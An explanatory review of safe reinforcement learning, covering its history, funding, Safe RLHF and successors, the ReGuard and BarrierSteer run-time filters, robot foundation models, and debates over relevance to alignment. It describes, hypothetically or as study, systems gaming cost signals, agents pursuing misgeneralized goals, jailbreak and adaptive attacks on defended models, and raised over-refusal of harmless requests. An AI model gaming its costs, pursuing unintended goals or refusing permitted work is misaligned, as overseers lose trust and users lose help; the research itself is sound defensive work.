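Control engineers were working on safe reinforcement learning (RL) before 2022, and machine learning conferences have not lost interest in it, so the research did not move from one field to the other. In December 2021, Brunke and colleagues, who worked at an aerospace institute in Toronto, described a steep rise in work from both fields over the previous five years. By their estimate, the safe RL literature had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand in the few years since the last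 review. Control engineers had also studied safe decisions under uncertainty long before deep RL existed, by designing controllers that adapt to unknown quantities or tolerate the worst disturbance within a known bound. The early papers on barrier functions, shields and predictive filters date from 2016 to 2018.

More than a thousand safe RL publications had appeared by 2021, while *Whose Safety?* counts 34 AI safety papers for 2020. The two figures cover different periods and venues, so they can't be compared exactly. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that most safe RL was never AI safety research in the narrower sense, even when OpenAI was building benchmarks for it.

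Machine learning conferences have also published safe RL throughout. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Baselines*, a reading list on GitHub, includes papers from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018, alongside one from the robotics conference ICRA. In 2025, researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology had at least three safe RL papers at ICLR, according to their news page *ICLR 2025*. One was about transferring a constrained agent to new conditions, another was about choosing the order of training tasks with safety in mind, and a third presented the HASARD benchmark. ICML accepted papers that year on masking unsafe actions and on learning safe policies from recorded data.

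The Toronto lab of Angela Schoellig, one of Brunke's co-authors, was already working in both the machine learning and control communities before 2022. Its page *Safe Robot Learning* lists a workshop at NeurIPS in 2021, events at ICRA and IROS in 2022, and a workshop at CDC in 2023. This sequence could be misread as a steady move from machine learning towards control, but Schoellig had spoken about safe learning-based control at the world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control in 2020.

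So the research as a whole doesn't seem to have moved into robotics and control. Those fields may well have gradually come to publish a larger share of safe RL than they did in 2019, but confirming that would require a count of papers.

### How far engineers have absorbed it

Many recent papers on safety filters come from engineering departments. CBF-RL, which trains a humanoid with a barrier filter, has four authors, all in mechanical and civil engineering at Caltech. Yang and colleagues received part of their funding from the Technology Innovation Institute, the oil company BP and the chemicals company Dow. Chen and colleagues, who trained controllers to avoid getting stuck behind obstacles, work in electrical, mechanical and aerospace engineering at three universities and had a grant from the US Air Force's research office. Kushwaha and Biron are electrical engineers. But barrier functions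 are a control method, so we would expect engineers to write these papers, and their affiliations are little evidence of who writes the rest of the safe RL literature.

Safe RL also seems to be entering RL teaching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives it its own chapter and uses drone networks to argue that safety is a design requirement for autonomous control.

Everyday engineering practice is further behind. Despite the large literature on safe RL, engineers have no settled procedure for getting a learned controller approved. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, describes the difficulty. Engineers have traditionally shown that a control system stays inside a known safe set, and regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration have certified it. A system that feeds camera images to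 a neural network is hard to verify in this way. The workshop participants called for new ways to certify machines in which perception and control are closely linked, and for controllers that can respond to events nobody specified beforehand. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found relatively little research that tested AI systems on physical machines.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

The Pennsylvania workshop grew out of a programme in which AI safety philanthropists helped pay for engineering research. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in partnership with Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and the foundation Good Ventures, invited proposals for $20 million in grants over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, a quarter of the planned total, and listed it under potential risks from advanced AI.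 According to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, the call followed a year of negotiation, which would mean the talks began in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Some of the concerns in NSF's call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) came directly from AI safety. NSF wanted to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it welcomed methods for reverse-engineering the internal logic of a trained model. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

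Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and plan a rigorous test. The larger projects also had to run experiments on an actual system. NSF excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, which probably ruled out much work on jailbreaks, the prompts that bypass a language model's rules.

NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. The projects are grouped by subject below.

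| Subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RL itself | 2 | Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Supervising, adapting or testing autonomous systems and power grids | 6 | Princeton; Virginia Tech with Berkeley; Illinois with South Carolina; Pennsylvania with Berkeley; Virginia; Nebraska with Augusta |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin |

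Only two projects are explicitly about safe RL, but several others are close to it. The Princeton team, for example, set out to build a safety filter, a supervisor that monitors a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary. NSF did not specify which round of proposals the 11 projects came from, so the programme may have spent more than this.

According to the workshop report, most of the programme's researchers came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, the study of machines that software controls. The rules of the call may have favoured them, because control engineering papers normally define a safety property and list the assumptions behind it already. Both would be much harder to write down in a study of whether a chatbot is honest.

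Through this programme, one of the AI safety community's largest funders was putting money into this work in 2023, so the community had not entirely abandoned it. But language models soon drew attention within the programme too. The organisers of the 2025 workshop invited specialists in language processing and machine learning theory to join the grant holders. The resulting research agenda included attacks on language models and the safety of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

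### Why AI safety researchers left

The arrival of language models trained from human feedback best fits the timing of the change around 2022. OpenAI published its paper on training models to follow instructions early that year and released ChatGPT in November. Training from human feedback is a form of RL in which people compare a model's answers and their preferences supply the reward. Researchers who had worked on RL for safety reasons could therefore apply much of the same expertise to a system that millions of people were about to use.

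Companies also had commercial reasons to prefer human feedback. Delaney and colleagues point out that it began as a safety technique but also makes models more helpful and less likely to give embarrassing answers. A company whose main product is a chatbot gains much less from a robot that learns without collisions. The workshop report's broader explanation is that AI companies give safety less priority because it is hard to make money from. That seems too sweeping, given the 80 papers, but it may well be true of safety work that doesn't improve the product.

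Like OpenAI, the Peking University group turned from safe RL to language models. Nothing specific to OpenAI can explain the Peking group's move, so language models probably had a strong appeal across the field.

OpenAI's closure of its robotics team, which became public in July 2021, is a weaker explanation. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said that progress was faster in areas with more data. The closure may have given OpenAI less reason to maintain mujoco-py. But Safety Gym never needed real robots, and OpenAI was already neglecting its training code before the closure. The closure looks more like another result of the company's shift towards data-rich problems than a separate cause.

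Some researchers also doubted whether safe exploration matters for advanced AI. These doubts may have made it easier to leave, but the timing suggests they were not the main reason.

### Why control engineers stayed

Control engineers and RL researchers have long disagreed about what makes a result worth publishing. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a valuable contribution in control usually needs a mathematical guarantee that the real system will be safe or stable, while RL researchers give more weight to measured performance and scalability. The same work attributes this difference to RL having developed in simulated environments and control in physical ones.

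Two papers from 2026 illustrate this. Chen and colleagues proved that their training method can stop after any round and still leave a stable controller, but they tested it only in simple simulations. Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX study was a large experimental comparison with no proofs about the methods. Each paper is reasonable by the standards of its own field but would probably be harder to publish in the other.

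Some work falls between the two standards. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves from stated assumptions that, with high probability, all the policies run during learning stay within its limit on expected cost. Control engineers expect this form of guarantee, though it still covers only average cost.

This difference in standards is much older than 2022, so it can't explain why anyone left, but it helps explain why control engineers didn't follow. Their proofs need equations describing how the system moves and a set of states it must avoid. A robot arm has both, but nobody has such equations for a conversation.

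Access to equipment probably matters less. Researchers run most safe RL in simulation, without a robot, and the CRAX study needed only one graphics processor. Universities can afford that, while the largest language models are sometimes out of reach, as Delaney and colleagues note. This can't be a strong reason for academics to stay with safe RL, though, because the Peking University group managed to switch. Labs that own humanoids or have access to test aircraft have more to lose by changing subject, but there is no direct evidence of how much this influenced them.

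Funding made it easier for control engineers to stay in their field. The Air Force, BP and Dow have aircraft or industrial plants that they want to control safely, and they still needed to do so after chatbots arrived. NSF and Open Philanthropy also paid for work on learning-enabled machines, so the engineers could continue without having to present their research as a contribution to the safety of language models.

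## Constraints and filters applied to language models and robot foundation models

Researchers have applied safe RL's two main tools, a limit on harm during training and a filter at run time, to language models and to robots controlled by large models. The algorithms needed few changes, but the guarantees are weaker, mainly because a neural network usually has to estimate what counts as harm.

### Constrained training with human labels

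The Peking University group behind Safety-Gymnasium brought constrained training to language models in 2023. *BeaverTails* (2023) introduced the group's dataset of human judgements and included an experiment that trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, with PPO-Lagrangian, the standard Safety Gym baseline. Dai, Pan and colleagues developed this into a full method in *Safe RLHF* (2023).

Ordinary training from human feedback asks people for a single preference between answers, which has to cover both helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a worker who must name one winner has to decide how much each quality counts. Dai and colleagues separated the two:

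1. Workers label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They rank answers to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness.
3. A reward model, a neural network that scores answers, learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, which fix its zero point: harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below.
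4. PPO-Lagrangian trains the language model on both scores.

The problem it solves is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0 ,$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, $R$ and $C$ are the reward and cost scores, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. One answer plays the part of an episode.

As with robots, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is too high and falls otherwise. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the update as

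$$\ln\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C ,$$

where $J_C$ is the average cost relative to the limit and $\alpha$ is a step size. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, an excess of 2 raises $\lambda$ to 1.22, and an average 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.82. Because the rule works on the logarithm, $\lambda$ never reaches zero and some penalty always remains.

Asking workers about helpfulness and safety separately made their labels more consistent. They agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

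Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B through three rounds of training. The workers judged 53.08 per cent of its answers to the test prompts harmful before training and 2.45 per cent after. Its Elo scores, calculated from people's head-to-head comparisons of answers, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Some of the gain in safety came from better training prompts, because from the second round researchers tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that succeeded to the training data. The adjustable penalty also helped, since none of the seven fixed penalties tested, between 0.01 and 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

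Safe exploration in the 2016 sense, avoiding harm while a system learns, is hardly an issue for language models. Harmful answers during training go to a cost model or, at worst, a paid worker, so the constraint matters for the finished model.

### Why a limit of zero still allows harmful answers

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every answer. They relaxed it to an average because RL methods can't easily enforce a rule on every possible answer. Safe answers can then offset harmful ones, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the constraint, although the second answer is harmful.

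Limiting the average cost is a worse safeguard in Safe RLHF than in Safety Gym, because Safe RLHF allows negative costs, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Safety Gym's costs are never negative, so a limit of exactly zero would rule out any unsafe step. The size of a negative cost in Safe RLHF also means very little, because the cost model is trained to treat its score roughly as the log-odds that an answer is harmful. A cost of −10 instead of −5 only indicates more confidence that an answer already rated safe is harmless.

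Peng and colleagues' remedy, RePO, replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so safe answers no longer earn credit. Safe answers in a batch then train the model only to be more helpful, while unsafe ones also carry a penalty. The penalty's weight can only rise, up to a cap.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. It gives the average cost, which had a limit of zero, and the share of answers that the cost model and GPT-4 rated safe.

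| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF easily met its limit with both models, but the cost model still scored 9 per cent of one model's answers and 23 per cent of the other's as unsafe. RePO reduced these shares to 4 and 9 per cent respectively, without making the models less helpful. The Llama results are the fairer comparison because Peng and colleagues trained both the Safe RLHF and RePO versions themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used a Safe RLHF version released by that method's developers.

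The cost model's scores are probably too favorable to every method, since the same cost model guided the training. GPT-4's scores were much less favorable. The two columns aren't directly comparable because GPT-4 evaluated mostly different prompts, but RePO was well ahead in both.

### Stricter limits since 2025

A model can also exceed the limit on average cost without its developers noticing, because they measure the average on a finite sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method sets some prompts aside and trains the model on the rest, under a stricter limit than the real one. It then measures the average cost on the reserved prompts and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. If the average is −3 and the margin is 2, the bound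 is −1 and the model passes a limit of zero. If the margin is 4, the bound is 1 and the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

HC-RLHF lets the designer set the maximum probability that it will return a model that actually exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues set this at 10 per cent and ran the method 30 times without getting an unsafe model. That is encouraging, but a method that failed 10 per cent of the time would still have a 4 per cent chance of producing no unsafe models in 30 runs. In a second test, they ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF once at each of five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the three loosest.

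The guarantee holds only for the average score from the cost model, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. It also depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which someone with a new jailbreak will not do.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the trained model's answers from lowest to highest, does the same for a reference model, and compares the two lists rank by rank. Ideally, the trained model would have the lower cost at every rank. A designer can give some ranks more weight, and weighting only the highest-cost ranks gives conditional value at risk.

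The constraint used in training is weaker than this ideal. It adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount (10 in the experiments), but ignores any ranks at which the trained model is worse. If the trained model's cost is 20 lower than the reference's over the safer half of its answers, then with equal weights the total improvement is 10, and the model passes no matter how bad the other half is. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the risk falls by the required amount only if no ranks get worse. They report that this condition is typically close to true by the end of training.

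With Safe RLHF, 93 per cent of a small model's answers were safe according to the cost model. RAD scored 97 per cent when it weighted only the worst answers, 92 per cent with equal weights, and 88 per cent when it concentrated the weight on a single rank. The 92 and 88 per cent figures varied a lot between the three training runs.

On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that neither method was trained on, GPT-4o-mini chose the 97 per cent version's response in 29 per cent of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 25 per cent; the rest were ties. Attention to the tail therefore seems to improve safety a little, but the 97 per cent version was also less helpful.

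Other papers change different parts of the method. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to maximise the average reward over only the worst share of possible answers to each prompt. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes.

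The limit on average cost therefore carried over to language models, and HC-RLHF gives it stronger statistical support than most robotics papers do. However, the cost signal is less reliable for language models than in simulation. A simulator registers every contact with a hazard, whereas the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly labelled answers as safe or unsafe only 86 per cent of the time. A language model can meet any of these limits and still give harmful answers that the cost model fails to recognise.

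### A guardrail that recovers instead of refusing

Most run-time safeguards for language models classify a prompt or an answer and block it if it looks harmful. This works acceptably when the worst outcome is harmful text, because blocking an answer does no harm. It works less well for an agent that is already acting. For example, if a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at speed, blocking its next command causes a crash.

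Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore built ReGuard, a safety filter for language model agents. Their co-author Jaime Fisac also co-wrote the theorem on perfect filters. ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that reads a text description of the situation, such as the contents of a shopping page. It uses its internal representation of that text to estimate the safety value of each possible action, which is the worst future margin, as in a reachability filter.

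The margin measures outcomes, regardless of how the agent words its actions. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent, it is the money left in the budget. Training uses the discounted reachability equation, and a simulator supplies the margins.

All three parts of the filter come from the same estimate. The monitor flags any action whose value is zero or below. The fallback picks the action with the highest value. The intervention rule allows the agent's action if the monitor approves it and otherwise substitutes the fallback. When the fallback has to write sentences, it blends the safety values with an ordinary language model's preferences so that the text stays readable.

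#### Driving by text

In the first test, a model read a description of a simulated car's position and surroundings and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. It had to reach the goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving the road. Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail's recovery policy drive all the time. One comparison policy had access to the simulator's exact state. Two others, labelled "one-step" here, learned from a judge's verdict on each action. The general-purpose models had no special training.

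| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability policy with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step policy, judged by the exact-state policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step policy, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
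| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the policy with full information, although it received only text. Its lead over the general-purpose models is less informative, because those models date from 2025 or earlier and the strongest of them was given little time to reason.

ReGuard's monitor correctly classified 99 per cent of the actions from which its fallback could still recover, but only 56 per cent of those from which it could not. It would therefore have allowed the other 44 per cent of unrecoverable actions, which is a serious flaw by the standards of a reachability filter for a robot.

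Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter over three language models of different sizes. The same copy of ReGuard, without retraining, gave each model the highest success rate of any guardrail tested. They mainly compared it with LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The retrained LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger, and it didn't help the cars reach their goals more often.

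Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard barely helped, even with the one-step policy that had reached the goal 81.9 per cent of the time by itself. The classifier flagged the danger one step before the crash, when no steering could prevent it. Detecting that the system is about to enter the failure set is too late if it has already left the safe set, the states from which failure can still be avoided. A monitor has to give its warning while its fallback can still succeed, so it makes sense to train the two together.

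#### Shopping and giving advice

In the second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart below $50 before checkout, with time to remove only five items. An untrained Llama model removed items without accounting for the expensive ones that would remain at the end. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, and three small Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods, but GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable model may not need a special filter for a task this familiar.

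In the third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver simulated by another language model. Pandya and colleagues gave it the direction the car should turn, so the test was whether it could persuade the driver. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent when ReGuard gave advice only if its monitor disagreed with the driver's plan. For a driver who listened only to urgent advice, they rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its advice in capitals.

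It intervened at 62 and 72 per cent of steps respectively, often enough that a human driver might well start to ignore the interventions.

When ReGuard advised the ordinary driver at every step, it only slightly outperformed the untrained model it was built from (84.9 against 82.4 per cent). The gap was wider with the driver who needed persuading (53.3 against 42.9 per cent).

ReGuard takes its filter design from control theory, including the ability to supervise an agent without access to the agent's weights. It lacks control theory's guarantee that the system will never enter the failure set, because its values are estimates and its monitor missed many states from which failure was unavoidable. Pandya and colleagues add that training needs a simulator that reports real consequences, which many agent tasks lack, and that each guardrail enforces one fixed definition of safety.

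### Barrier functions on a model's hidden states

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. The hidden state changes with every new token (a word or piece of a word), so a control engineer can treat it like the state of a moving machine. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a control barrier function to these changes.

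The training data consists of safe and unsafe answers, with the hidden state recorded at every token. A neural network $b$ learns to give positive values to states from safe answers and negative values to states from unsafe ones. The labels are crude because every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening phrase.

While the model writes, BarrierSteer checks $b$ at each token. If the value is negative, it finds the smallest change to the hidden state's movement $u$ that satisfies

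$$\nabla b(h)^{\top}u+\alpha\,b(h)\ \ge\ 0 ,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state. This is the barrier condition for a robot that can move in any direction at any speed. The assumption is more reasonable here than for a humanoid, because software can overwrite the hidden state directly. The solution is a short formula that takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 140 to 191 for the closest earlier method.

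Tran and colleagues tested four models against nine kinds of attack. The training data came from the same kinds of attack but contained different harmful requests. They also tested the models against an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the defended model and was not used in training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Nine attacks, before | Nine attacks, after | Adaptive attack, before | Adaptive attack, after |
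|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The defence works very well against familiar attacks but inconsistently against attackers who adapt to it. Gemma's results under adaptive attack also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

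Scores on general knowledge and rates of refusing harmless requests changed little, but Qwen's score on a school mathematics test fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent. Three of the four other steering methods in the comparison caused about the same drop, so the problem is not specific to BarrierSteer.

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method pushes an unsafe state back towards the safe set. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen from 25 to 3 per cent. The model also refused 77 per cent of the harmless requests in a test of overcaution, up from 29 per cent, and its general knowledge score fell from 56 to 38.

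Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them into a single function that is positive only when all 14 are. On Qwen, the share of harmful answers fell from 22.8 per cent to an average of 4.7 per cent with one barrier and to 0.9 per cent with the combined function. A company could add a barrier for a new rule without retraining the existing ones.

BarrierSteer's theorem states that a correction satisfies the barrier condition for the merged function, so a state inside the learned safe set stays there and one outside moves back towards it. This guarantee holds only locally, over a single step. At $\alpha=0.01$, the setting used for the main results, an unsafe state has to recover only 1 per cent of its shortfall per token, so a short answer may end before the state is safe. The evidence that BarrierSteer works is therefore experimental.

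Tran and colleagues also note that the guarantee applies to hidden states and depends on the network $b$ having learned the right boundary. The boundary has to be learned because nobody can write down a function that is positive exactly when an answer is harmless, whereas in the corridor example $h=10-x$ is the distance to the wall by definition.

### SafeVLA and other constrained robot models

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fetch the mug", and outputs a robot's movements. SafeVLA (Zhang et al., 2025) applies constrained RL to such models, fine-tuning them to complete tasks while a Lagrangian penalty limits the expected total safety cost. In its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, simulated robots find, pick up and fetch objects.

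Safe reinforcement learning transfers better to robot foundation models than to language models, because a simulator can count collisions exactly, without a trained model of harm. The safety limit still applies to an average, so a single run can exceed it. *VLSA* (2025) argues that SafeVLA treats safety as a soft objective and has no way to enforce a boundary at run time if the model outputs an unsafe action. It proposes a barrier-function layer, a familiar tool in control engineering, that corrects the model's actions without retraining.

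*ShieldVLA* (2026) similarly criticises Lagrangian training for leaving some violations or making the robot too cautious. It replaces the Lagrangian penalty on cost with a reachability value function learned from camera images. Training optimises for reward where the function indicates that the robot is safe, and for recovery near danger. Across five benchmarks, its total safety cost was on average 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

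ShieldVLA gets its safety scores from another vision-language model, which grades scenes against a written rubric. People therefore don't have to label every image, but the method brings back the problem of relying on a learned model to judge harm, which SafeVLA can avoid in simulation.

*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses danger during learning more directly. It trains a robot model under a cost limit inside a learned video simulator, which predicts what the camera would see after each action and how unsafe the result would be. The robot can make its mistakes in simulation, but the quality of the training depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

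Other work adds protection after training. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) chooses among the candidate actions of already trained SafeVLA models at run time, checking both that an action looks safe and that the task can still succeed afterwards. It also tracks whether the robot is repeating its recent moves, because a robot can avoid collisions without making progress, as when barrier-filtered navigation leaves it trapped behind a pillar.

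### Semantic safety and collision avoidance in Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's robots run on versions of its Gemini models, and the company divides their safety between layers. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the upper layers keep conversation respectful and reason about whether an action is safe before the robot takes it, while low-level systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance when needed. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* groups the safeguards as semantic, physical and operational, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover.

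Semantic safety means respecting the many common-sense limits of a place where people live. A barrier function can keep a gripper 10 centimetres from a child, but it doesn't represent whether the gripper holds a toy or a bottle of pills. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) recalls that roboticists in 2009 dismissed building Isaac Asimov's laws into robots because the laws are in English. Language models can process English, so the paper gives them written rules, called constitutions, and uses software to propose amendments that bring the models' judgements closer to people's.

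The accompanying ASIMOV benchmark measures how often a model's answers about what is safe match a human's. Some of its questions come from real hospital injury reports, such as one about a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's case. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes training the robot's reasoning model on questions like these.

A second version of the benchmark, introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), added video and rules for particular robot bodies, such as limits on force or reach. Models did worse with images and video than with text, and had trouble keeping to the limits of a given body. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, reports that every leading model in that study broke such constraints at least 30 per cent of the time when it had to combine them with physics and visual input. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which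 newer ones have since replaced, so the current rate may be much lower. Even so, industrial standards for safety functions require a level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, which a benchmark score doesn't provide.

Google released the next generation, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the system's reasoning model, ER 2, is better at noticing when a person is close, and that it stops the robot until the area is clear. A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, checks whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, reports impossible tasks or asks a person for help.

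Stopping is a sensible fallback for a robot arm bolted to a bench, but it is less obviously safe for a humanoid in mid-stride, which has to keep moving its legs to stay upright. Pandya and colleagues' distinction between refusing and recovering therefore applies here too.

Dividing the work this way lets control engineers keep their guarantee where it can still hold. A collision-avoidance system works with distances and speeds, so engineers can define its failure set and test it without understanding the large model above it, as they do in run-time assurance for aircraft. The semantic layer has no such set, so engineers have to judge its safety by its measured accuracy. The layers may also fail together, for example if both rely on the same camera and it misses a person behind a chair.

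## Arguments over its relevance to general-purpose AI

Researchers can build constraints and filters into language models and large robot models, though with weaker guarantees than for simpler machines. There is a separate dispute, older than this work, over whether such measures reduce the dangers that most concern AI safety researchers, such as a very capable system with the wrong goal.

### Do constraints only move the problem?

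In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues acknowledged that not everyone considered constrained RL a key part of safety. For advanced AI, the central concern is alignment, which means getting an agent to behave as its user intends. A reward function can look correct and still produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Critics argue that constraints move this problem without solving it, because constrained RL still needs a reward function, and usually cost functions, and a designer can get either wrong.

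Suppose a cleaning robot has a contact sensor only on its front bumper, and its designer sets a cost of 1 for each contact the sensor detects. The robot can knock over vases by driving backwards and still have a total cost of zero.

Ray and colleagues replied that people don't have to write the costs by hand. Much AI safety research at the time aimed to learn rewards from human data, for example by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred, and the same techniques can be used to learn costs. They also conjectured that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do would make safety rules easier to learn and reuse. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward learned for assembling one product may be useless for the next.

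Later work supports the first part of this reply. Dai and colleagues learned a cost model from human labels and used it to make a language model much less harmful, although the cost model misjudged about one answer in seven. Reuse across tasks was only a conjecture in 2019, and one reason to doubt it is that even if the rule against hitting people is universal, the network that detects when someone is hit has to work in each new setting. A network trained in a factory might not recognise a child behind a sofa.

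Learning from people has other difficulties. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, point out in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that most kinds of human data, even in unlimited quantities, fit many different reward functions. The learned reward function can also depend heavily on assumptions about how the data reflect what people want. Costs learned by the same techniques would have the same weaknesses.

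The paper also contains a better argument for limits. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm well under normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. They therefore want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising. A cost limit has this property, but the agent still gains from any harm that increases its reward and isn't counted in the cost. The cleaning robot gains in this way if reversing gets the job done faster.

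So the critique seems right about harms that are hard to define, but it is much weaker when a designer can state the constraint exactly, as with a speed limit or a spending cap.

### Accidents and intentions

Another objection is that safe exploration deals with accidents, while the worst outcomes might come from an agent that does exactly what it intends. AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated this online in 2019 and 2020, joined by Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym.

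Hubinger started from a change in how agents explore. If an agent explores only by taking occasional random actions and its ordinary policy is safe, those actions are safe on average as long as the environment is forgiving enough. Whether it is forgiving enough is a normal engineering question. Newer agents increasingly learn how to explore, so a single policy decides both what to investigate and how to use the results. Ideally, such an agent explores when the information would help it achieve its goal.

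But this information helps the agent pursue the goal it already has, which may be the wrong one. Suppose an agent was meant to learn to reach the end of a maze but learned to go to a green arrow, which marked the end of every training maze. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, exploring will help the agent find its way around, but it won't lead the agent to try both the arrow and the end to discover which one its designers wanted. Hubinger considered this the most worrying case, because exploration makes the agent more capable without correcting its goal.

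Shah replied that Hubinger was combining two kinds of exploration. Exploration across episodes comes from an algorithm that people designed, such as one that adds random actions so that the agent does better in later episodes, and the agent doesn't decide to do it. Exploration within an episode is the policy's own behaviour. For example, OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 would check how much health a monster had in the current game, because that had varied during training.

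In machine learning, Shah added, safe exploration usually means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. Shah thought that this was almost unrelated to whether an agent explores in order to deceive or hurt people, and that the two problems shouldn't share a name. An agent uncertain about its goal would have a reason to investigate what the goal should be. Hubinger accepted this but doubted that anyone knew how to give an agent the right uncertainty.

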